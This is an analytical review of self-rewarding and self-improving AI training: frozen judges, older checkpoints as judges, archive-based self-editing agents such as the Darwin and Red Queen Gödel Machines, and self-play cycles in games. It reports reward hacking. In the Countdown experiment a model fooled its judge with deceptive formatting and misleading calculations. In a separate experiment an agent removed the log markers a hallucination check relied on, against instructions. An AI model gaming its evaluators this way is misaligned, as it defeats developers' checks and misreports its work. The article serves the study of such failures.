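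With a stored key, answering "1" to everything earns a reward only on problems where the stored answer is "1". This helps even if the older checkpoint is no better a judge than the current model, as long as the current model cannot influence its answers.

However, errors in the original model's labels are permanent. If its most common answer to a problem is wrong, every pass through the data pushes the new model towards that answer. In principle, an improving model could correct such labels by voting again. Voting again exposed training to collapse, though, and the comparable accuracy suggests that it brought little benefit here.

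A small number of true answers also helps in deciding when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, for this purpose. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so the checkpoint that did best on this sample was close to the best on the others. Choosing by the model's own reward would have favoured a checkpoint from after the collapse. In this case, it was valuable to keep older versions but dangerous to let the newest one choose among them.

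They also tried training on only the easiest third of DAPO. They selected these problems either by how often the original model got them right, which needs an answer key, or by how often it gave its most common answer, which doesn't. With either selection, the model went through the problems three times without collapsing and became about as accurate as one trained on the whole set with true answers. Selecting problems that the model already answers consistently may work because its most common answer to them is more often right.

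### Frozen judges

A stored answer key is safer than a frozen judge that reads each new answer, because the model can learn what the judge will accept. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 18 from 3, 4 and 6 as 3 × 4 + 6. Qwen2.5 7B proposed solutions, and a frozen copy of it labelled them correct or incorrect. A program also checked the solutions, but its verdicts did not affect training.

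The researchers tried four prompts for the judge. Early in training, the judge rejected almost all wrong solutions with every prompt. With three of the prompts, the model then learned to get wrong solutions accepted by using deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. Its reward from the judge increasingly diverged from the program's verdicts, and it did poorly on the final tests. The model could manipulate the judge even though the judge saw only the text marked as the answer, not the model's explanations.

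With the fourth and most explicit prompt, training worked about as well as when the checking program supplied the reward, and both gained roughly 20% over the baseline. But Simonds and colleagues had refined their prompts to reduce the number of wrong solutions the judge accepted, and counting those requires some way to tell which solutions are wrong. Without a checking program, a developer might not learn which of the four prompts to trust until the model had exploited the other three.

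An imperfect judge can still help a model improve. On simple integration problems, the frozen judge accepted about 10% of incorrect solutions and rejected about 10% of correct ones, but the model still improved. The judge accepted somewhat more wrong solutions as training went on. In a further experiment, the model also wrote its own practice problems and reached 43% on the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, an 8% improvement. It then stopped improving, and Simonds and colleagues think the frozen judge's limitations were probably the reason.

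A stronger judge helped more. With GPT-4o as the judge, a version of Qwen2.5 7B with additional reasoning training rose from 50% to 67% on the same exam and was still improving when the experiment ended. GPT-4o scored only 42% when it took the exam, so it could usefully check solutions from a model that was better at solving the problems. Simonds and colleagues also found GPT-4o harder to fool. The exam has only 20 problems, though, so the exact scores mean little.

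*What Is Missing* compares a fixed judge with one that changes. The judge writes a short description of what an answer lacks, and software converts the answer and the description into vectors that represent their meaning. The more closely the two vectors point in the same direction, the higher the score. This method produced ties in 2% of pairs, compared with 43% for marks out of ten.

In the experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained in several ways. GPT-4o-mini then compared 1,000 answers from each resulting model with answers from the original and picked the winners.

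| Source of the preferences | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Random | 49.9% |
| Marks out of ten | 50.1% |
| Missing content, moving judge | 51.3% |
| Missing content, fixed judge | 52.0% |

A win rate from 1,000 comparisons varies by about 1.6 points by chance, and none of these differences is statistically significant. The training loss fell further with the fixed judge, but that only means the model fitted this judge's preferences more closely. The experiment therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either kind of judge and no evidence that any of the training worked.

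The main evidence for keeping the labels fixed is the majority-vote experiment, where the labels changed during training and one simple answer could match them on every problem. The Countdown experiment shows that freezing a judge does not by itself prevent reward hacking. A judge that updates might learn to reject exploits or come to accept more of them, but none of these experiments tests an updating judge on Countdown.

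### Using older versions as bad examples

The self-rewarding loop can also run out of useful pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with the ordinary loop for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers in each pair. The average gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores shrank ninefold because the model's answers to the same prompt had become more alike.

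The formula for DPO shows why this slows learning. Let w be the preferred answer and l the rejected one. For any answer y, let

r(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

This is how much more likely the model in training, π, makes the answer than a frozen reference model does, on a logarithmic scale. DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(d), with d = β × (r(w) − r(l))

where β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each training step moves the weights in proportion to

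(1 − σ(d)) × (∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l))

Here ∇log π(y) is the change in the weights that would most quickly make y more likely. If w and l are close paraphrases, the two changes nearly cancel, and the model learns very little from the pair.

Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the preferred and rejected answers distinct by using older and newer versions of the model. In each round, the current model and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one, and the initial model's worst becomes the rejected one, unless the current model's worst scored as low or lower. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores the best of these above its own best, the new answer becomes the preferred one. The current model then trains on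 the updated pairs.

Each round takes about twice the work, so the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four of the ordinary loop. GPT-4o judged some of the outcomes, and the researchers checked others against known answers or, for HumanEval's programming problems, with tests.

| Measure for Llama-3.1-8B | How it is scored | Before the loop | Ordinary loop | Temporal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
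| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | GPT-4o | 5.96% | 19.69% | 29.44% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | GPT-4o | 8.73% | 19.92% | 27.94% |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-4o | 6.3 | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| MT-Bench, out of ten | GPT-4o | 4.81 | 5.66 | 5.89 |
| ARC, science questions | Known answers | 53.1% | 53.8% | 54.9% |
| GSM8K, school maths | Known answers | 53.0% | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | Known answers | 50.5% | 51.8% | 54.4% |
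| HumanEval, programming | Tests | 22.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% |

The temporal version improved on both kinds of measure, but the size of the improvement differed. With GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate was almost five times that of the starting model. On the tests with known answers, it gained between 1.8 and 4.2 points. Smaller gains are to be expected on those tests because the researchers had not collected training data for them, and even small gains on an outside measure are some evidence of improvement. Its lead over the ordinary loop was only 1.1 to 2.6 points, which on HumanEval meant four of the 164 problems.

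Longer answers explain some of the higher win rates. The average length of an AlpacaEval answer rose from 1,324 before the loop to 2,063 after the temporal version, and model judges often favour longer answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the temporal version kept most of its lead over the ordinary loop after adjustment for length. For Llama-3.2-3B, the temporal version won 8.2% of comparisons and the ordinary loop won 3.4%, but after the adjustment both won 3.4%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the temporal version led by less than one percentage point even before the adjustment.

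Most of the benefit came from the initial model, which supplied answers for the model to move away from. Without the temporary future model, four rounds produced a win rate of 29.06%, compared with 29.44% for the full method. The procedure never allows an answer from the initial model to become the preferred one, however good it is, so it can't recover a skill that training has damaged. It also reinforces any difference between the old and new answers. If the new answers are both better organised and longer, the model learns both traits.

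### Checking verdicts against the previous version

The previous version can also act as a second judge. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) observe in *CREAM* that the ordinary loop forces a choice even between two equally good answers, then trains the model as if the choice were certain. They argue that the resulting errors accumulate over several rounds, which may explain why gains diminish in models of around 7 billion parameters.

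CREAM avoids written marks, which small models handle badly. It ranks answers by r(y), the quantity in the DPO formula, so the model prefers the answers that its training has made more likely. The previous version ranks the same answers, and the method computes a consistency rate C from how well the two rankings agree. The training loss is then

C × loss(w over l) + (1 − C) × loss(l over w)

If C is 1, this is ordinary DPO. For lower values, the loss is smallest when σ(d) = C, so with a consistency rate of 0.8 the model learns to prefer w with 80% confidence, and with a rate of 0.5 it learns to treat the two answers as equal.

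This is a sensible way to handle noise in the judgments. If a preference changes from one version to the next for no good reason, the model should not learn it with full confidence. The method helps much less with stable bias, because successive versions share most of what they have learned. If both versions overrate confident prose, their judgments will agree and C will stay high. The method may also hold back a real improvement, since the judgments of a new version that has corrected an old mistake will disagree with those of its predecessor.

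The researchers report that CREAM improved the consistency of the rankings and performance on benchmarks. The benchmark results are the more relevant evidence, because two versions of a model can become more consistent by sharing a bias. In the majority-vote experiment, consistency was highest when the model had stopped solving the problems.

### Training the judge on known answers

If the judge is the weak point, developers can train it directly. In the temporal experiment, both the ordinary loop and the temporal one improved considerably when AutoJ-13B, a separate judge model, replaced the model as judge. The smaller AutoJ-6B worked about as well as self-judging. A model can also become a better judge of its own work if an outside source can check its judgments.

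Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models to judge their own solutions to math problems. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program compared them with the true answers. The model then judged whether a solution was correct and got a reward when its verdict matched the program's. The researchers used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions so that the model couldn't do well by approving everything. They also left out problems on which every solution was wrong.

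Training the models to solve problems did little to improve their judging. When they judged another model's solutions, ordinary training on the true answers moved the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 45.6% to 46.0%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 59.8% to 55.2%. Training on verdicts raised their accuracy to 62.3% and 65.7%, respectively. These results count against the hope behind the self-rewarding loop, that a model's judgment will improve as its answers do.

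Training a model to judge solutions did, however, help it solve problems. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems after training on solutions only, on verdicts only, or on both in alternation.

| Model size | Solutions only | Verdicts only | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

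Alternating between the two tasks beat training only on solutions by 0.9 to 2.5 points, but took more computation. Mixing the tasks within each training step was less effective, and lowered accuracy to 37.2% at 7 billion parameters. The models trained only on verdicts also wrote much shorter solutions, with about a quarter as many tokens at 7 billion parameters as those trained only on solutions.

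Chen and colleagues think that models trained on verdicts detect their own mistakes earlier and write less text on checks that change nothing. To test this, they gave versions of the 7-billion-parameter model the beginning of a solution with errors inserted and had them continue it. The version trained on verdicts recovered and reached the right answer more often than the original model or the version trained on solutions.

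Better judging also made the verdicts useful for choosing among answers. Before training on verdicts, adding the smallest model's verdicts to a majority vote lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on one set of problems and changed it very little on three others. That fits Mirzaei's finding that small Qwen models choose answers less accurately than a majority vote does. After the training, adding the verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three of the four sets and made no difference on the fourth. The largest gain, on AIME 2025, amounts to one problem out of 30.

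These models don't improve from their own judgments alone, because the true answers determine which verdicts earn a reward. But the results suggest that developers may get more from a limited supply of true answers if they use it to train the judge as well as the solver. The experiments cover only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so they don't show whether this also holds for larger models or for tasks such as writing.

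DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, applies the idea to proofs, which have no short answer to check against. DeepSeek trained a verifier on proofs scored by human experts, then used it to reward a model for writing proofs. The model also had to assess its own proofs, and it received a higher reward for an accurate assessment than for claiming that a flawed proof was sound.

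The verifier could learn to give the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist, so the developers trained another evaluator to check whether the reported faults were really in the proof. This evaluator resembles the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding, but it was trained on examples of the verifier's reports that human experts had marked. As the proof writer improved, its proofs became harder to judge, and the developers had each one checked many times to label new training data for the verifier. As with the repeated inspections of olympiad proofs, the new labels will still omit any fault that the verifier always misses.

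## Agents that search an archive of their own older versions

Training on verdicts changes a model's weights. An agent can instead rewrite its harness, which takes so little storage that a developer can keep every version.

The Self-Taught Optimizer (Zelikman et al., 2024) was an early system of this kind. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes it as a "meta-agent" that writes other programs and whose own code changes according to how well those programs work. In the paper's own system, one agent instead both solves coding tasks and edits its own code.

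### Keeping every version

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change on a coding benchmark instead. It begins with a single agent, which has a frozen model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

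1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes the feature into its code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it looks strong.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

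weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent, which it hasn't explored yet.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used in the search, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. These tasks ask for changes to real Python projects. On the 50 tasks used in the search from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

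Part of the Polyglot gain was luck or overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents on the whole benchmark, the first scored 14.2% and the best 30.7%, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. The first agent did equally well on the 50 search tasks, so those tasks were not simply easier. Because the whole benchmark includes them, the best agent probably solved slightly under 30% of the other tasks, which is still about twice the first agent's score.

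Some of what the agents learned was specific to one model. The Polyglot search used o3-mini, and when the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the best one scored only 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the first. The SWE-bench agent transferred much better, scoring 59.5% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the first agent.

Zhang and colleagues also changed how the system picks the version to edit.

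| Which version the system edits | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| None (the first agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the latest working version, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Any version, chosen by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Any version, but the first agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress. That variant has to build on its latest version even when the last edit made it worse, so much of the archive's value may come from being able to return to an earlier version. Always editing the best version recovers 16.7 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench without an archive. The other 10.3 come from sometimes branching from a version that wasn't the best. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

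The agents also seem to have become better at editing themselves, since progress was slower when the first agent wrote every edit (last row of the table). The table gives only one figure per variant, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so gaps of eight to ten points are probably real if the other variants' scores vary about as little between runs.

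In all of these runs, an outside test scored the versions. The agents proposed the changes, but their opinions of the results did not affect the scores. One feature the search found was a form of self-judgment, in which an agent makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best. This feature could help an agent's chances only by making it pass more tests. The experiments are therefore good evidence for keeping an archive, but not for letting a model judge the versions in it.

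An automatic check can also fail if the agent can edit what the check reads. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce hallucinated tool use, in which an agent claims to have run a tool it never ran. A program looked for this using markers in the agent's logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been told not to.

### Scoring a version by its descendants

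The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents partly by their own scores, but a good coder doesn't necessarily have good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, therefore scores a version together with everything that descends from it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, use the same score, called clade metaproductivity (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants):

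CMP = successes in the clade / attempts in the clade

Suppose version A solves 30 of 50 tasks and its three children solve 20 of 50 each. Its CMP is 90/200, or 45%. Version B solves 25 of 50, but its three children solve 30 of 50 each, so its CMP is 115/200, or 57.5%. The search will tend to branch from B, even though A itself solves more tasks.

The search doesn't always pick the version with the highest CMP, because a clade with few attempts may have a low score by chance. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random success rate for each version from the range that its clade's results make plausible, then picks the version with the highest draw. To decide which version to test next, it does the same with each version's own results. It also limits how fast the archive grows. In most of the experiments by Iacob and colleagues, the archive holds about N^0.6 versions after N tests, or about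 63 after 1,000 tests.

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends this search to tasks other than coding. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that codes better will also be better at editing itself, which makes sense for a coding agent. But an agent doesn't become a better programmer by getting better at reviewing scientific papers. Each version in *Hyperagents* therefore contains a task agent and a meta-agent that edits the code of both the task agent and itself. This lets the method of improvement change too, but the evaluation stays fixed.

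### Replacing the judge during the search

No automatic test exists for a newly written scientific paper, but a reviewer can be tested against records of which papers conferences accepted. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses this difference to improve the reviewer and the agents in one search. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

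Each version in the archive is a shared workspace that holds task agents, a judge and a meta-agent. The meta-agent can edit all of them, but not the program that runs the search and records the scores. In most experiments, every judge runs on the same frozen model, so improving a judge means rewriting its instructions and code. The most common change turned a one-line instruction into a detailed rubric.

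The search consists of epochs, and each epoch ends at a checkpoint:

1. During an epoch, one frozen judge scores every task agent.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops other judges and scores them on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers.
3. At the checkpoint, a challenger replaces the frozen judge if its score on the anchor is higher. If they tie, the old judge stays.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old judge. It keeps test results, the agents themselves and their stored outputs.
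5. The new judge scores the stored outputs of an older version only when the search returns to that version.

The third step scores each judge by a lower confidence bound on its accuracy. If a judge gets S examples right and F wrong, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how plausible each accuracy is given those results. A judge that gets nine out of ten right scores 0.64, while one that gets 80 out of 100 right scores 0.73. The second judge scores higher despite its lower raw accuracy because nine out of ten could easily be luck.

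This guarantees that, if every estimate is within η of a judge's true accuracy on the anchor, a new judge is at most 2η less accurate there than the one it replaces. The guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of example, and if the old judge was poor, the new one can be too.

Replacing a judge takes a lot of computation because earlier records must be rescored, so the judge can change only at checkpoints, which come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a search with 12,288 evaluations, the last checkpoint comes at 8,192, and all the checkpoints together require at most 16,383 rescorings. If the judge could change after every evaluation, the total could reach about 75 million. With this spacing, the judge in place after the last checkpoint guides the final third of the search.

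### Erasing old scores

Scores from different judges should not be averaged together. Suppose a lenient judge accepted 40 of version A's 50 papers, and then a strict judge accepted six of version B's ten. If A keeps its old scores, it leads B by 80% to 60%, even if the strict judge would have accepted only a third of A's papers.

Iacob and colleagues tested this with a control run that kept the old scores. They compared the ranking of versions before and after each replacement of the judge, using a correlation that is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In the control run, the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above, so a new judge had little influence on the search. Replacements also eventually stopped in that run. When old scores were erased, the correlation settled well below 1 and did not recover, although the strongest line of descent survived.

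These results show that erasure changes the ranking, but the new ranking may not be better. The final reviewers' accuracy on the anchor was 95.0% with erasure and 92.9% without, each with an uncertainty of about ten points. In the run that never replaced its reviewer, the reviewer was accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers by the end, although its accuracy on the anchor was only 78%. The writer had probably learned what this reviewer accepts, and the search could no longer distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

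*Who Grades the Grader?* (July 2026) describes a second design with an anchor. The design evolves an agent's skills together with the metrics that score the agent, and anchors the metrics by checking them against known answers. Iacob and colleagues consider this the work closest to their own, and cite its finding that the anchor keeps the metric reliable. Their design differs mainly in placing the judge inside the system that rewrites itself, so one edit can improve both the judge and the agents it scores.

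### Code

DeepSWE is a set of 113 software-engineering tasks with tests. Iacob and colleagues kept 28 of them out of the search and split the tasks so that no code repository appeared in more than one part. The baseline was Hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel search method and a fixed evaluation. The baseline and the Red Queen version both used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort for the coder, and the Red Queen version added a code reviewer. After the searches, the researchers also ran the best coders at higher reasoning effort.

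| Coder, tested on 28 held-out tasks | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in a basic harness | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Baseline search | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Red Queen search | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

In the headline result, the Red Queen coder solved 23 of 28 tasks (82.1%) against 21 (75.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. It also led at the other two effort levels, but on the same tasks, so these results add little independent evidence.

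It is also doubtful that the reviewer's verdicts produced the gain. The search replaced its code reviewer three times before it created the winning coder and eight more times afterwards. Every reviewer before the last accepted nearly all the coders' patches, including 82% to 100% of those that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues conclude that these reviewers gave the search "almost no signal". Each of the three early replacements scored higher on the anchor than the reviewer before it, so a reviewer can improve and still accept most failing patches. Requiring a minimum anchor score might have kept such reviewers from influencing the search.

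The last reviewer was better but still poor, accepting 35% of passing patches and 21% of failing ones. Any help it gave the winning coder was probably indirect. The search rewarded versions for reviewing well on the anchor, and 83% of accepted code edits changed parts that the coder and the reviewer both used, so an edit kept because it improved reviewing could also have improved coding.

On Polyglot, the Red Queen coder solved 71.7% of 166 held-out tasks and the baseline solved 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. The Red Queen search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. In a July blog post, Iacob and colleagues explain that testing requires running the whole coding agent, while a review takes a single query by default. They also suggest that the reviewer detects qualities that tests miss, such as whether code is easy to maintain, but the held-out results can't show this because they come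 from tests.

The same framework can change the tasks instead of the judge. In one experiment, agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the search gradually added obstacles to the robot's path. The researchers then had the agents write reward functions for jumping, which the search had never tested. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. The sample is small, but a physics simulator measured the jumps, so the result didn't depend on a judge's preferences.

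### Proofs

For proof writing, the anchor is a set of olympiad proofs graded by human experts. The evolved grader agreed with these grades more often than any other grader Iacob and colleagues tested. They then had three graders mark each prover's solutions to 20 held-out problems: the fixed prompt ProofAutoGrader, the grader from the baseline search, and the evolved grader. They also compared against Huang and Yang's hand-built pipeline for olympiad problems.

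| Proofs that received full marks, out of 20 | ProofAutoGrader | Baseline's grader | Red Queen grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang's pipeline | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Baseline prover | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Best Red Queen prover | 8 | 9 | 12 |

The best Red Queen prover had the highest average mark, 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for the hand-built pipeline and 3.73 for the baseline. Excluding the Red Queen grader's marks, the prover's average falls to 4.03, slightly below the pipeline's 4.08 but still above the baseline's 3.60. None of these differences is reliable, because there were only 20 problems.

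Only the Red Queen grader ranks its own system's prover first for full marks. This would be expected if the prover had learned to satisfy the graders that guided it, but the grader may also be right. Its marks moved closer to human ones after a later edit added instructions to give credit to proofs that differ from the reference solution or cite standard results briefly. Human experts could settle the question by marking the three or four proofs on which the graders disagree.

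The improvement also needed a long search. At a cost closer to the baseline's, the Red Queen prover had the same average mark as the baseline, 3.73. In the University of Cambridge's July news item *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the team stresses that the work is preliminary and that longer searches are needed to find out how far the method can scale.

### Papers

The largest reported gain is in paper writing, where no outside test exists. Each writer wrote 100 papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, and four reviewers accepted or rejected them. The table also shows how each reviewer did on 100 human-written papers, half of which conferences had accepted.

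| Reviewer | Accuracy on human papers | Accepts human papers | Accepts baseline writer | Accepts Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Accepts best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana prompt | 63% | 13% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Hyperagents | 73% | 25% | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Baseline search | 88% | 45% | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Red Queen search | 80% | 32% | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | | | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

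On average, the reviewers accepted the Red Queen writers' papers 1.78 times as often as the baseline's at a similar search cost. For the best writer, whose search cost five times as much, the ratio was 1.86. The Red Queen reviewer came from the same search as these writers, but excluding it only lowers the ratios to 1.64 and 1.70. All four reviewers accepted the Red Queen writers' papers more often than the baseline's, although the difference for the Sakana prompt is small enough to be chance.

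The reviewers' agreement is weak evidence because all four run on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers. They differ only in their instructions and code, so a writer that moves towards GPT-5.5's preferences could get more papers accepted by all four. Their acceptance rates for the best writer's papers also range from 5% to 86%, so the panel is a poor guide to how many of those papers deserve acceptance.

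The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage. The fixed judge in its search appears to have been the Sakana prompt, which accepted only one of its writer's 100 final papers. A judge that rejects nearly everything gives a search little basis for choosing between versions. Part of the gain could then come from a judge with a more useful threshold, which a fixed judge could also have had.

Iacob and colleagues showed none of the papers to human reviewers. Human readers could check whether the experiments in a paper took place, which matters a lot when the writer starts from only a title and an abstract. They could also compare two papers written from the same abstract without knowing which system wrote which. If they preferred the Red Queen paper in 60 of 100 pairs, that would be about two standard errors above chance and much stronger evidence than the panel's votes. Experts often disagree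 about research, so each pair would need several readers.

### Correcting a lenient reviewer

The reviewer from the baseline search was the most accurate on human papers, but it accepted machine-written papers more often than human ones, from 1.42 times as often for the baseline writer to 1.91 times for the best Red Queen writer. Iacob and colleagues treat this as self-preference, though the comparison can't distinguish favouritism from a difference in quality.

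To correct it, they changed what the search rewards in a reviewer. After each replacement, the system collects the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting them:

score = ½ × accuracy on accepted human papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected human papers + ¼ × share of the collected papers it rejects

In practice, the search uses a lower confidence bound for each term. In tests, the Red Queen reviewer from before this change accepted 38 of the 50 human papers that conferences had accepted and four of the 50 they had rejected. The reviewer from after the change accepted 31 of the first group and one of the second. On the first two terms, the older reviewer scores 0.61 and the newer one 0.555, so the newer one wins if it rejects at least 22 percentage points more of the collected papers.

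The older reviewer's instructions are to accept a coherent contribution with adequate evidence even if the presentation has flaws. The newer reviewer's instructions list several conditions that a paper must meet and include the line "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone." Both wordings appeared early in the search, and the new reward determined which one was selected.

The newer reviewer accepts 32% of human papers and between 29% and 31% of the Red Queen writers' papers, which Iacob and colleagues describe as equal stringency. But it accepts only 10% of the baseline writer's papers, so the match doesn't hold for machine-written papers in general. Equal rates would also be fair only if the papers were equally good, and nobody has measured that. The reviewer gets the same reward for rejecting a good machine-written paper as for rejecting a bad one. This adds a bias against machine-written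 text, which may cancel the earlier bias in its favour or overcorrect for it.

The anchor contains only human-written papers, so it can't show which of these happened. If it also included machine-written papers with verdicts from human experts, the search could reward a reviewer for judging those papers correctly rather than for rejecting them.

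## Games, where the rules decide who wins

When two versions of a chess program play each other, the rules determine the winner, so neither version's opinion of who won matters. Luck can affect a short match, but playing more games reduces its effect. Games therefore remove the biased judge, but they leave open whether a version that beats its predecessors is actually better at the game.

Many game programs learn by self-play, in which a program plays against itself or its earlier versions and learns from the results.

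### Winning every match without improving

Suppose version one of a program usually plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. Version two learns to beat it by usually playing paper, version three switches to scissors, and version four goes back to rock. Each version wins 76% of its games against the one before, excluding draws. Under the Elo formula, that is a 200-point lead, so a developer who rates each version only by its match against its predecessor sees the rating climb by 200 points a round. Version four is then rated 600 points above version one, which predicts that it would win 97% of their games, but it would win only half because the two play identically.

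Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, define this kind of cycle. Let f(a, b) be positive if a beats b. Versions π₁ to π_L form a cycle of length L if each beats the one before it and the first beats the last:

f(π₂, π₁) > 0, f(π₃, π₂) > 0, …, f(π_L, π_(L−1)) > 0, and f(π₁, π_L) > 0

The rating goes wrong because a win can come from skill or from a style that happens to suit the opponent. A simple way to write this is

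rating lead of a over b = skill(a) − skill(b) + matchup(a, b)

The skill differences cancel around a cycle, but the matchup terms don't have to. All the versions in the example are equally skilled, so the 600 points come from three matchup advantages of 200 points each.

Playing against many past versions shows that the apparent progress isn't real. Version four wins 76% of games against version three, 24% against version two and 50% against version one, for an average of 50%. There is nothing better to learn in rock-paper-scissors, but in a game that rewards skill, a version that has to beat varied opponents can't rely on a style that works against only one of them.

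Czarnecki and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. If the archive contains a complete layer, a new strategy that beats every member must come from a higher layer. A strategy from a lower layer would lose, and one from the same layer would already be in the archive, so it would have to beat itself. If the archive contained only rock, a new strategy could win by playing paper, which is in the same layer.

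### How common cycles are

In real games, both skill and style affect who wins. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesise that these games are shaped like a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another in cycles, and narrow at both ends, because there are few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to everyone.

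"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player uses its first stones to encode an identity number, reads the opponent's number, and looks up in a table which of them should lose. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can contain enormous cycles. Sensible players don't do this, so we can't infer from the proof how often training runs into cycles.

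The researchers also studied nine real games, typically with about 1,000 players of varying strength, and found the spinning-top shape in all of them. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in real-world chess too, partly by counting the three-way cycles that pass through each strategy.

Czarnecki and colleagues then tested how many past players a learner needs. They started with a small group of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a strategy that beat the group on average. They always chose the weakest strategy that qualified, which makes this a hard test. Small groups went in cycles. Larger ones became stronger but then got stuck. Above a critical size, which differed between games, nearly all groups reached the strongest strategies. In an artificial game made up entirely of cycles, no group was large enough.

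### From a gate to a league

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by self-play in 2017. Each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. The margin was meant to filter out luck. Between two equal players, the share of wins in 400 games typically varies by 2.5 percentage points, so an equally good network would pass about one time in 50. A true win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points, so the rule still allowed small improvements.

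Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) soon removed the gate in AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero keeps a single network, updates it continually and always uses the latest version to generate games. It won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. This shows that a program can reach that level without the gate, but not that removing the gate helped, because AlphaZero differed in other ways and 60 wins in 100 games is only two standard errors above an even score.

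The gate wouldn't have ruled out cycles anyway, since it compared a new network only with the current best. Matches against opponents outside the lineage are better evidence of real improvement. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that such simple self-play can work because looking ahead during play and a well-designed network place a program high on the spinning top from the start, where there are fewer cycles to get stuck in.

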